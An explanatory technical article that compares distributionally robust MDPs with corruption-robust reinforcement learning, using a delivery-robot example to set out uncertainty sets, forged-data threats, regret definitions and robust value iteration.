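# Distributionally robust MDPs and corruption-robust reinforcement learning: which threat each addresses and where their guarantees overlap

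## Two meanings of robust reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. "Robust" reinforcement learning can mean either training an agent that still performs well when its environment changes or finding good behaviour from data that someone has corrupted. *Understanding Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, 2023) covers both. The first is called distributionally robust reinforcement learning and is based on robust Markov decision processes, while the second is called corruption-robust reinforcement learning.

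### The decision process

Both bodies of theory start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes it with five terms. A state is the agent's current situation, such as the position of a vehicle or the health of a patient. An action is one of the options available in that state. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of moving to each next state s′ after action a in state s, and they don't depend on anything earlier. A reward is the number the agent receives at each step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

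Much of the theory divides time into episodes. An episode lasts H steps, H being the horizon, and then the process starts afresh. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns per episode on average, over all the luck in the transitions. (Other formulations let the process run for ever and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then does the job of the horizon.)

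A delivery robot at a depot has one parcel and a choice of two routes. On the short route, it delivers the parcel on time with probability 0.7 and otherwise fails. On the long route, it always delivers the parcel late. An on-time delivery is worth 1, a late one 0.6 and a failed one 0. Each episode is one delivery, so H = 1. The short route has value 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and the long route has value 0.6, so the best policy is to take the short route, by a margin of 0.1. These are the values in the nominal MDP, which is the decision process before anyone or anything disturbs it.

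The reward here depends on where the robot ends up, as in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026). In an ordinary MDP, one could instead give the short route a fixed reward of 0.7, its average, and the best policy would stay the same. Grand-Clément warns that this shortcut fails in general for robust MDPs. It would fail in the robot example because the short route would keep its value however bad the roads became.

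When an episode has several steps, a good decision has to count what it leaves for later. Chen and colleagues compute the best policy backwards from the last step. Let Vₕ(s) be the best value obtainable from state s at step h onwards, with the value after the last step equal to 0. Then, summing over next states s′,

Qₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

and Vₕ(s) is the largest Qₕ(s, a) among the available actions. This is the Bellman equation. (Its robust version replaces the average over next states by the worst such average in a set.)

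Suppose the robot has two parcels to deliver in turn, and a failed delivery leaves it stranded for the rest of the episode. For the last parcel, the short route is better, with an expected reward of 0.7 against 0.6 for the long route. For the first parcel, the short route gives an expected total of 0.7 × (1 + 0.7) = 1.19, and the long route gives 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The best policy therefore takes the long route for the first parcel and the short route for the second. If the first delivery fails, the robot can't deliver the second parcel either, which is why errors about transition probabilities do more damage over long horizons.

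### Where the experience comes from

Usually nobody knows the transition probabilities, so the agent has to learn from experience. With a simulator, also called a generative model, the agent can try any action in any state any number of times. A hundred simulated trips down the short route would typically give an estimate within about 0.05 of its true success rate.

In live interaction, or online learning, the agent finds out only about the actions it takes, so it must balance exploration (trying things to learn about them) against exploitation (doing what already looks best). A robot that gave up on the short route after failing on its first three attempts, which has a probability of 0.3³ or about 1 in 37, would never discover its mistake. A robot that always split its trips evenly between the routes would lose 0.1 on every second delivery.

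In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, often the log of an earlier decision-maker. If the previous dispatcher nearly always used the long route, the log contains little about the short one. The difficulty is coverage, meaning whether the dataset includes enough of the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

For live learning the usual score is regret, the return an agent loses while it learns. If the agent plays policy πₖ in episode k, and V* is the value of the best policy, then over K episodes

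Regret(K) = [V* − V(π₁)] + [V* − V(π₂)] + … + [V* − V(π_K)].

A robot that makes 1,000 deliveries and takes the long route for 200 of them has a regret of 200 × 0.1 = 20. A failed delivery on the short route adds nothing to the regret, which depends on expected values rather than actual outcomes.

In an undisturbed environment with S states and A actions, where transition probabilities may vary by step, the best achievable worst-case regret grows like √(SAH³K) for large K, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues show that low regret also yields a single good policy, because a policy picked at random from the K policies has an expected shortfall of Regret(K)/K. For the robot with a regret of 20, that is 0.02.

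### Two questions about one robot

Suppose roadworks begin after the robot has chosen the short route. This is a deployment shift, a change in the environment after the choice of policy. If the chance of arriving on time by the short route drops to 0.59, the route's value is also 0.59, and the long route is now better, provided the roadworks don't affect it.

In a robust MDP, the designer deals with this in advance by specifying an uncertainty set, a collection of transition probabilities that might hold after deployment, and looking for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. If the short route's on-time probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, that route guarantees only 0.5. The long route guarantees 0.6, so the robust policy takes it. If the roads never change, this choice lowers the on-time probability of each delivery by 0.1.

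Zhong illustrates deployment shift with a moving robot trained in a simulator with one coefficient of friction and then used on a surface with another. Roboticists call the resulting drop in performance the sim-to-real gap, and Chen and colleagues give it as a main motive for robust MDPs. Their formulation differs from the ordinary problem only in its performance criterion, and the learner still gathers its samples from the nominal environment.

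Now suppose that the roads stay the same but someone forges part of the delivery records, and the robot must still find the better route. The forgery is an example of data corruption, an adversarial change to the rewards or transitions from which the agent learns its policy. Say the log holds 100 trips by the short route, of which 70 arrived on time. If the forger relabels 11 of those 70 as failures, the success rate in the log drops from 0.70 to 0.59.

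*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gives real cases with the same structure: click fraud in online advertising, patients in clinical trials who do not follow their prescriptions, and attacks on agents in computer games. In these cases, performance is still measured by value in the nominal MDP, but the data the agent learns from is corrupted.

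The short route has the same figure, 0.59, in both stories. But the robot should take the long route after the roadworks and the short one after the forgery, since the short route then still succeeds seven times in ten. A method that marked down every risky option would choose correctly after the roadworks, but after the forgery it would take the long route, as the forger wanted.

### One vocabulary for two problems

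The two lines of work began separately. Operations researchers developed robust MDPs in the mid-2000s, notably in 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, although Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973. Corruption-robust learning began in 2018, when Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme studied bandits (MDPs with a single state) with corrupted rewards. Lykouris and colleagues extended this work to multi-step problems in 2019.

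The two fields nevertheless share most of their vocabulary, which can mislead readers. "Nominal" means the centre of the uncertainty set in distributionally robust MDPs and the uncorrupted environment in corruption-robust reinforcement learning. This causes little confusion because both are the undisturbed process. "Adversary" is more confusing. In Grand-Clément's notes the adversary, or "Nature", is an imagined opponent who picks the transition probabilities from the uncertainty set that are worst for the policy. No real attacker is needed, since the change in probabilities can come from something like roadworks. The adversary of Lykouris and colleagues interferes with the learning itself. Before each episode it observes the learner's randomised policy and the history so far, then decides whether to replace that episode's environment with one of its own. The practical difference is that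 this adversary acts before the learner settles on its final policy, whereas Nature acts afterwards.

The same percentage of "contamination" can mean different things in the two fields. In robust MDPs, 10 per cent contamination usually describes an uncertainty set containing every mixture that gives weight 0.9 to the nominal probabilities and weight 0.1 to any distribution. The short route's chance of success then lies between 0.63 and 0.73. In corruption-robust offline learning, 10 per cent contamination means that an adversary may replace a tenth of the dataset. An adversary free to choose which records to replace would turn ten of the 70 successes into failures, which would lower the apparent success rate to 0.60, equal to the long route's, while the true rate remained 0.7.

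Robust MDPs can also use data, which further blurs the distinction. Grand-Clément motivates uncertainty sets partly by estimation error. A designer with a finite log can draw confidence intervals around the observed frequencies and look for a policy that does well for every set of probabilities inside them. That policy's worst-case return is a valid guarantee with at least the probability that the uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities. This protects against sampling error in accurate records, but not necessarily against forged records. From the log with 59 successes in 100 trips, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.69, which excludes the true rate of 0.7.

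"Regret" has the most meanings of all. Nominal regret is computed from each policy's value in the nominal MDP, as in the formula above. A policy's robust value is its expected return under the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set, and robust regret sums, over episodes, the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy played. If the short route's on-time probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, a robot that takes the long route for 1,000 deliveries has a robust regret of 0 and a nominal regret of 100. A robot that takes the short route every time has a robust regret of 100 and a nominal regret of 0.

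The definitions also vary within each field. Lykouris and colleagues formally compare each episode with the best policy for that episode's environment, corrupted or not, and then bound the total by nominal regret plus CH, where C is the number of corrupted episodes. Zhong's talk contains two criteria for distributionally robust training. One is to maximise worst-case value, and the other is to minimise the largest gap, over all the environments considered, between a policy's value and the best value attainable in the same environment. The two criteria lead to different choices for a robot that must commit to one route. The long route is better by worst-case value, 0.6 to 0.5. The short route is better by largest gap, which is 0.1 for the short route (when its on-time probability is 0.5) and 0.3 for the long route (when the short route's on-time probability is 0.9).

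## Identifying the threat: before or after the policy is chosen

In the robot's story, the forger acted before the robot chose a route, and the roadworks began afterwards. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference in timing to separate two older fields. Distributionally robust optimisation prepares for changes after the decision by picking the one that performs best under the worst probability distribution in a set. Robust MDPs extend this to sequences of decisions. Robust statistics estimates a quantity from samples that already include errors or outliers, which is close to the task of a learner with corrupted data.

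### Who moves first

Blanchet and colleagues describe three ways a decision based on data can go wrong. In overfitting, the sample is so small that the decision fits it and little else. In distributional shift, the environment where the decision takes effect differs from the one that produced the data. In data contamination, the data come from a contaminated version of the environment where the decision takes effect. They class overfitting and distributional shift as errors after the decision, and contamination as an error before it.

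Write θ for the decision, ξ for the random outcome and ℓ(θ, ξ) for the resulting loss. Against errors after the decision, the robust choice solves

min over θ of [ max over Q in B of E_Q ℓ(θ, ξ) ],

where B is the uncertainty set, here a collection of distributions around the observed data, and E_Q is the average under distribution Q. This is a min-max problem. The decision-maker commits to θ, and the environment then turns out to be some member of B. The data contain no clue about which one, so the only loss the decision-maker can promise not to exceed is the loss under the worst member.

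Against errors before the decision, Blanchet and colleagues propose a min-min problem:

min over θ of [ min over Q in R of E_Q ℓ(θ, ξ) ].

R, the rectification set, contains the distributions that the data might have followed before the contamination. The decision-maker chooses θ together with the most favourable repair of the data. The reasoning is that the adversary has already moved, the decision will take effect in the clean environment, and the data still hold information about that environment. (With rewards in place of losses, the two problems become max-min and max-max.)

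The order of moves motivates optimism but does not prove that it works. The best support comes from estimating an average. Suppose nine deliveries took 10 minutes each and a typing error turned the tenth into 1,000 minutes. The plain average is 109 minutes. If the loss is the squared distance from the estimate, and R allows a tenth of the data to change, the min-min solution changes the 1,000 to 10 and estimates 10, because the loss is then zero. Blanchet and colleagues also state a theorem that a min-min estimator can recover the mean of contaminated data with the best possible dependence on the contamination fraction, the dimension and the sample size. The theorem requires the clean data to have thin tails, and it restricts R to distributions whose mean barely moves when a small part of the data is removed.

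Optimism in choosing between two routes means believing that the routes are good. This is riskier than optimism in estimating an average, which means believing that the honest records agree with one another.

### The forged records in numbers

Suppose the robot's log holds 1,000 trips by each route. On the short route, 700 trips arrived on time, which matches the true rate of 0.70. Every long-route trip arrived late, for a reward of 0.6. A forger then relabels 150 of the short route's successes as failures, which lowers its estimate from 0.70 to 0.55. The designer knows that someone may have altered up to 15 per cent of either route's records, but not which ones.

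Blanchet and colleagues note that replacing up to a fraction ε of the samples is equivalent to moving their distribution by at most ε in total variation. The uncorrupted log therefore lies within radius ρ = 0.15 of the forged one. For the short route, moving 0.15 of probability from success to failure lowers the value to 0.40, and moving it the other way raises the value to 0.70. For the long route, moving 0.15 from late to failed lowers the value to 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, and moving it from late to on time raises the value to 0.51 + 0.15 = 0.66.

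| Route | True value | Estimate from the forged log | Worst case, ρ = 0.15 | Best case, ρ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Long | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

A robot that chooses by worst-case value takes the long route. Its worst-case estimate of 0.51 is a valid lower bound, since the route's true value is 0.60, but the choice is wrong and loses 0.1 on every delivery. A robot that trusts the forged estimates makes the same mistake. A robot that chooses by best-case value correctly takes the short route.

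The optimistic rule succeeds here because the forger made the better route look worse. A log with 550 successes could also have come from 400 real successes and 150 failures relabelled as successes. The optimistic rule would choose the short route in that case too, and would lose 0.2 on every delivery. No rule that uses only the log and the radius can choose the better route in both cases. Knowing which route the forger wanted the robot to take would help.

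Optimism also gives no protection against changes after deployment. Suppose the log is uncorrupted and the short route's success rate is 0.55, but worsening roads may lower success rates by up to 0.15 after the robot has chosen. The optimistic rule still takes the short route because it estimates that route's success rate at 0.70, and the actual rate may fall to 0.40. The long route guarantees at least 0.51, even if the change affects it too.

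Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, also separate past corruption from later change within reinforcement learning, and call the two approaches "not directly comparable". This is right about the guarantees as they stand, because a bound on robust value concerns figures like the 0.51 above, whereas a bound on nominal regret concerns the distance from the true best value of 0.70. The sizes of the two bounds therefore can't be compared directly, though one kind of bound can sometimes be derived from the other with some loss.

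In practice, methods don't always use pessimism against future changes and optimism against past corruption. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeats the distinction but cites work on outliers that uses a min-max form, with extra information about the contamination to shrink the set of distributions. Zhong presents a pessimistic method for corrupted logs, which trains several estimates of each action's value and relies on a low quantile of them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) reports that optimising for the best distribution in a set recovers many estimators from robust statistics and also gives rise to upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which take the action with the highest plausible value. Yet Lykouris and colleagues call such algorithms "easily manipulated", because the usual confidence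 margins account for sampling error but not for falsified data, so a few false results early on can steer a learner away from the best action.

### Five questions about a threat

Timing alone does not settle which guarantee applies. Someone with a particular threat in mind needs to answer five questions:

- What does the disturbance alter?
- Does it act before or after the choice of policy?
- How much can it alter, at each step and in total?
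- What does the adversary see before acting?
- In which environment does performance count?

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into five components: the starting state, the observation, the execution of the policy, the transition and the reward. Robustness to a change in one component does not establish robustness to a change in another. The paper also warns against mistaking an effect for a cause. If a new policy visits states that are rare in the log, the data no longer match what the agent encounters, but this is the coverage problem of offline learning rather than a deployment shift, because the environment has not changed.

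*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) implements 17 robust algorithms and tests them under 273 configurations of disturbance. The shift a method was meant to address did not reliably predict where it did well. A designer can therefore classify a threat to identify the relevant guarantee, but not to determine which algorithm will perform best.

Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes that occur between training and deployment from those that occur during interaction, and allow for both at once. Their scheme does not cover forgery of a finished log, because all five components worked normally while the agent collected the data.

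A robust MDP caps the change at each step by the radius ρ but doesn't cap the total, so Nature may use the full radius at every step of every episode. A corruption budget caps the total, but the adversary may replace the entire environment within a corrupted episode. Lykouris and colleagues count the corrupted episodes. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up the largest change at any state and action at each step, with separate totals for rewards and transitions. They measure changes in transitions by the full L1 distance. Disturbances with similar transition totals can have very different episode counts. If the short route's success rate drops by 0.01 in each of 1,000 episodes, the count is 1,000, but the transition total is only 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. If an adversary instead blocks the short route completely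 in ten episodes, the count is 10 and the transition total is 10 × 1.4 = 14.

An adversary that sees more can do more damage with the same budget. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), the learner first assigns a probability to each action and the environment draws a reward for each. The adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and the history, and can alter the rewards. The learner then draws its action, so the adversary has to use its budget without knowing whether the learner will take the action it has corrupted. If the learner's choices are predictable, the adversary can corrupt the best action only when the learner is about to take it. Chen, Du and Jamieson study both a "non-cheated" adversary, which decides before seeing the policy for the episode, and a "cheated" adversary, which may wait until it has seen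 the learner's state and action at each step. The regret bound they prove is larger for the cheated adversary.

An adversary who reads a fixed dataset before altering it can do more damage than one who adds bad records without seeing the data. In a robust MDP, the adversary, called Nature, sees the whole policy before choosing the worst-case model.

Finally, the environment used to measure performance can differ. A robust MDP uses the worst environment in the uncertainty set, and Chen, Du and Jamieson use the nominal MDP. In Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, the learner both observes and earns the altered reward, and regret compares the learner with the best single action under the altered rewards. If C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's reward, moving from altered to honest rewards changes the regret by at most 2C, so the choice should be explicit when C is large.

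### Four threats classified

| Threat | What changes | When | Limit | What the adversary sees | Where performance counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with the wrong friction | Transitions | After the choice of policy | Radius per step | The policy (an imagined adversary) | Worst environment in the set |
| Click fraud | Rewards | During learning | Total budget | The history and the learner's current probabilities | Altered rewards, or the nominal environment |
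| Poisoned log | Any field of a record | Before learning | Fraction of the records | The honest log | Nominal environment |
| Changed patient population | Starting states, perhaps transitions | After the choice of policy | Size of the change in the mix | The policy (an imagined adversary) | Worst population in the set |

The friction example seems to break the timing rule, because the simulator was wrong before training began. Which threat applies depends on whether the data contain enough uncorrupted experience of the environment where performance counts. A poisoned log comes mostly from that environment. The simulator's output contains no data from it, so cleaning that output cannot reveal the real friction, and the designer has to guard against a range of values. If the simulator's output were instead treated as corrupted data from the real floor, every episode would count as corrupted.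 C would then equal the number of episodes, and a bound that grows with C would guarantee nothing.

In click fraud, a bot may repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, so that the platform shows a competitor's advertisement instead. Suppose an advertisement draws clicks on 5 per cent of genuine views and its rival on 4 per cent. After 1,000 genuine views and 300 fake ones, the better advertisement has about 50 clicks in 1,300 views, or 3.8 per cent, and looks worse than its rival. This counts as 300 corrupted episodes but only about 15 units of altered reward, because only 5 per cent of the fake views would have brought a click had they been genuine. Corruption can also occur without malice. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme also give the example of a restaurant that diners like less while there is construction next door. A system that learns from reviews should disregard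 those weeks if they are a small part of the record. Permanent building work that starts after the system has chosen its recommendations would be a deployment shift.

A poisoned log may contain false states and actions as well as false rewards. In the formal model that Zhong presents, the adversary can alter the state, action, reward and next state of a record, and performance is still measured in the clean environment. Changing only the actions can be enough to make the worse route look better. If a forger takes the original honest log and relabels 150 on-time trips by the short route as trips by the long route, the short route has 550 successes in 850 trips, an average reward of 0.647, while the long route's average rises to 750/1,150, or 0.652. A defence that checks only the rewards would miss this attack, because every reward in the log is genuine.

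*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen and colleagues, lists clinical trials among the applications of distributionally robust learning. Whether a change in the patient population is dangerous depends on what the state records. Suppose a drug helps 80 per cent of patients with a certain trait and 40 per cent of those without it, while an older treatment helps 60 per cent of everyone. If the state includes the trait, the best policy gives the drug to patients with the trait and the older treatment to the rest. That policy stays best however the mix of patients changes, though its average result varies. If the state omits the trait, the drug appears to help 70 per cent of patients when three quarters of them have the trait, but only 50 per cent when one quarter do. The best single treatment then changes from the drug to the older one, and the designer sees a shift in transition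 probabilities.

Many analyses fix the starting state, so a guarantee may not account for the mix of patients. A standard way to include it is to add an artificial first state that leads to each kind of patient with probability equal to that kind's share of the population. A change in the population then becomes a change in that state's transition probabilities.

The last question matters when, for example, patients ignore their prescriptions. Lykouris and colleagues give such patients as an example of corruption, which suits a trial that aims to find the best treatment for people who take it. But if patients in ordinary practice will ignore their prescriptions just as often, the trial data already describe the environment where performance matters and need no correction.

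### Altered observations and adversarial rewards

Some threats change what the agent observes without changing the data or the transition probabilities. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the state-adversarial MDP to model an agent with misleading sensors, such as a car with an error in its GPS position. At each step the environment is in a true state s, and an adversary shows the agent another state from a permitted set B(s). The agent acts on the state it is shown, but the environment transitions from s. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and the transition probabilities change, as when a robot's mass or length changes. In a partially observable MDP, the usual model of imperfect sensors, observation errors follow fixed probabilities instead of being chosen by an adversary.

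For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues derive a Bellman equation for the value under the worst adversary. They also prove that a deterministic policy may not be good enough and that there may be no policy that is best in every state. An example with two junctions shows both results. Only a left turn earns the reward of 1 at junction A, only a right turn earns it at junction B, and the adversary can make either junction look like the other. Without an adversary, the best policy turns left at A and right at B, but an adversary who swaps the junctions reduces its value to 0 at both. Always turning left earns 1 at A and 0 at B, and always turning right does the opposite. Tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average at each junction whatever the adversary shows, and no deterministic policy does at least as well at both. A policy that was best at both junctions would have to earn 1 at each, and no policy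 can do that against this adversary.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the loss is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at any permitted false version of that state. A policy that reacts smoothly enough to its observations therefore loses little. But the constant is large: with a discount factor γ of 0.9, it is 182 times the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, no policy can be worth more than 10 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when that distance is below about 0.055. This makes the bound more useful as a reason to train for smoothness than as a certificate of robustness.

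Another line of work lets an adversary choose new rewards in every episode, with no limit on the total corruption, while the transition probabilities stay fixed. The learner competes with the best single policy in hindsight. Lykouris and colleagues acknowledge that such a method gives a better result than theirs when only rewards are corrupted and the corruption is not too small. But Chen, Du and Jamieson point out that these methods rely heavily on uncorrupted transitions. The methods typically weight each observed reward by the inverse of the probability of observing it, and that probability depends on how the environment moves between states. A robot whose customers set new prices every day could use such a method as long as the roads stayed the same, but the guarantee would no longer hold if someone could also interfere with where the robot ended up.

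## Computing a policy for the worst transitions in a set

A robust MDP replaces the nominal MDP's table of transition probabilities, called a kernel, with an uncertainty set U of kernels. If V(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under kernel P, the designer solves

max over π of [ min over P in U of V(π, P) ].

The inner minimum is the robust value of π. In the basic version of the problem, Nature picks one kernel from U and keeps it fixed. The policy may be history-dependent, meaning each action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, whereas a stationary policy depends only on the current state. An ordinary discounted MDP always has a stationary policy that does at least as well as any history-dependent one, but a robust MDP may not, because an agent with memory can sometimes infer which kernel Nature picked.

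Grand-Clément proves that a best policy exists whatever the uncertainty set. How hard it is to compute depends on the shape of the set.

### Rectangular sets

Most of the theory assumes rectangularity, which lets Nature choose the worst case separately for each state or each state-action pair. An (s, a)-rectangular set gives each state-action pair its own set U(s, a) of next-state distributions, and contains every kernel that takes one distribution from each U(s, a). In an s-rectangular set, Nature's choices in different states are independent, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

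Suppose a single road crew can disrupt both of the delivery robot's routes, changing their transition probabilities by at most 0.3 in total variation, summed over the two routes. This uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not (s, a)-rectangular, because more disruption on one route leaves less for the other. Always taking the short route guarantees 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40, and always taking the long route guarantees 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, since in the worst case the whole 0.3 falls on the route the robot takes.

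The robot can do better by randomising. If it takes the short route with probability 0.375, moving 0.3 of probability on that route lowers its expected reward by 0.375 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.1125. Moving 0.3 on the long route lowers it by the same amount, 0.625 × 0.3 × 0.6. This mix earns 0.6375 without disruption, so it guarantees 0.525. If 0.3 could be moved on each route independently, the set would be (s, a)-rectangular, randomising would not help, and the best guarantee would be 0.42.

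Both facts are general. Grand-Clément shows that an (s, a)-rectangular problem always has a best policy that is stationary and deterministic, assuming, as throughout, that the set is closed. An s-rectangular problem has a stationary best policy if the set is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, but that policy may need to randomise. Under the same conditions, the order of moves does not affect the value. In the road-crew example, if Nature announced in advance that it would move 0.175 on the short route and 0.125 on the long one, both routes would be worth 0.525, and the robot could do no better than before.

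### The robust Bellman equation

The equation comes from Nature's side of the problem. With the agent's stationary policy fixed, Nature picks next-state distributions in each state to make the agent's total reward low. If U is rectangular, Nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. Nature therefore faces an ordinary MDP, in which an action is a choice of distributions and the reward is minus the agent's reward. This MDP has a Bellman equation, and one fixed kernel is optimal for Nature from every starting state.

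The designer then picks the best action in each state against that response. For an (s, a)-rectangular set and a discount factor γ, this gives

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ].

For an s-rectangular set, the maximum runs over probability distributions over actions, and the minimum runs over Nature's joint choices in state s.

The equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction. If two guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in any state, then for a fixed action and a fixed distribution the two right-hand sides differ by at most γd, since the rewards are the same and an average of differences cannot exceed the largest difference. Taking the minimum over distributions and then the maximum over actions cannot raise the difference above γd. Each update therefore multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses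 by at most γ, and after t updates the distance to the solution is at most γᵗ times the initial distance.

Robust value iteration applies this update repeatedly:

1. Start from any guess, such as V = 0 in every state.
2. For each state and action, compute r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) for every possible next state.
3. Find the lowest average of these numbers over the distributions in U(s, a).
4. Set the new V(s) to the highest of these worst-case averages over the actions.
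5. Stop when no state's value changes by more than ε(1 − γ), which guarantees that V is within ε of the solution. Otherwise return to step 2.
6. In each state, take the action that attains the maximum.

Only step 3 differs from ordinary value iteration. It is easy with a total variation set of radius ρ, where it sorts the next states by the numbers from step 2 and moves probability ρ from the best to the worst.

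Suppose the robot now delivers parcels indefinitely, with γ = 0.9, and a failed delivery strands it permanently with no further reward. Let ρ = 0.1. If V is the value of standing at the depot, the short route is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9V) in the worst case and the long route 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.9V). Starting from V = 0, the short route is better in the first update, at 0.60 against 0.54. The long route is better in the second, at 1.026 against 0.924, because the robot's later deliveries now have value and a failure would lose them. The long route remains better in every later update, and V rises through 1.37 and 1.65 towards 2.84. For ε = 0.01, Grand-Clément's general bound is 64 updates, but about 30 are enough here.

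Step 6 can magnify the error in V. If V is within ε of the solution, the resulting policy's value is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best, which is 0.18 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. To guarantee a policy within 0.01 of the best at the same γ, a designer has to compute V to within about 0.00056.

### Three uncertainty sets, three answers

The type of uncertainty set can matter as much as its size. For the earlier example of a robot with a single parcel, the table gives the worst case for each route under three common (s, a)-rectangular sets.

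| Set around the nominal distribution p | Short route | Long route | Robot switches to the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius ρ | 0.7 − ρ | 0.6(1 − ρ) | above ρ = 0.25 |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius κ | lowest success rate within κ of 0.7 | 0.6 | above κ ≈ 0.023 |
| Contamination, weight R | 0.7(1 − R) | 0.6(1 − R) | never |

With total variation, Nature can move the same amount of probability on either route, but each unit moved lowers the short route's value by 1 and the long route's by only 0.6. The short route's value is 0.1 higher at ρ = 0 and falls by 0.4 more per unit of radius, so the two routes are equal at ρ = 0.25, where each is worth 0.45.

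The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution q from p is the sum of q(s′) × ln(q(s′)/p(s′)) over next states. It is infinite if q gives any probability to a state that p rules out. The long route always delivers, but late, in the nominal MDP, so no distribution with finite divergence includes a failure, and the route's value stays at 0.6 however large the radius κ is. The short route already fails sometimes, so it can get worse, and its success rate can fall to 0.6 once κ reaches 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023.

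A KL set thus favours actions whose outcomes are certain. That is reasonable if the nominal MDP lists everything that can happen, but dangerous if a landslide could close the long route, because the set excludes that event by construction. The same problem arises when a designer estimates p from a log that happens not to include a possible failure. Reversing the two distributions in the formula allows such events, so the long route could then fall to 0.6 × e^(−κ).

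A contamination set consists of the mixtures (1 − R)p + Rq, and the worst-case q puts all its weight on the next state with the lowest value. For both routes that state is a failed delivery, worth 0, so both lose the same fraction of their value and the short route still has the higher value.

Over many steps, contamination acts like a smaller discount factor. Suppose the reward r(s, a) does not depend on the next state, and let m be the lowest value of V in any state. The worst-case value of an action is then

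r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) Σ p(s′)V(s′) + γRm.

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it shifts all values by a constant without changing which action is best. The robust policy is therefore the optimal policy for the nominal MDP with discount factor γ(1 − R) instead of γ. If γ is 0.95 and R is 0.1, the new factor is 0.855, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), shrinks from 20 steps to about 7.

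A shorter horizon can make a policy less cautious. The robot with two parcels in the earlier example takes the long route first to avoid stranding itself before the second delivery. Under contamination, the second delivery is worth only 0.7(1 − R). Once R exceeds about 0.52, that is too little to justify the long route, and the robust robot takes the short, risky route for both parcels. A designer who wants protection against particular risky actions needs a set that treats actions differently.

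### What fails without rectangularity

Suppose one of two roads is permanently closed, and the robot does not know which. Each day it picks a road, earns 1 if the road is open and 0 if it is closed, and returns to the depot. Each day's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous day's. The best stationary policy tosses a coin every day, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. A robot with memory can toss a coin on the first day, see whether the chosen road is open, and take the open road from then on, which is worth 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. This is a simplified version of an example by Grand-Clément.

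The set in this example is rectangular, since only the transitions from the depot are uncertain, but it has two members and no mixtures of them. If the set were convex, memory would give no advantage, because Nature could choose a kernel under which each road is open half the time. Grand-Clément also constructs a convex set in which the same unknown probability determines the transitions from two different states, and every optimal policy for that set also depends on history.

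Without rectangularity, even evaluating a given policy may be infeasible. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every node once and returns to the start. This problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large instance in reasonable time. In the proof, the nodes are states, the agent has only one action, and it earns 1 whenever it is at the starting node. The uncertainty set links the states by requiring the probabilities of entering each state to add up to 1, as the probabilities of leaving it do. The worst transitions keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible, and they can achieve the theoretical minimum return only if the network contains a full tour. Computing the policy's worst case would therefore reveal whether a tour exists.

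For non-rectangular sets, the robust Bellman equation still has a unique solution, and value iteration still finds it. But the solution need not be the robust value of any policy, because it may combine worst cases that no single kernel in U contains. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards only if U always contains one kernel that is the worst in all states at once, which only rectangular sets guarantee.

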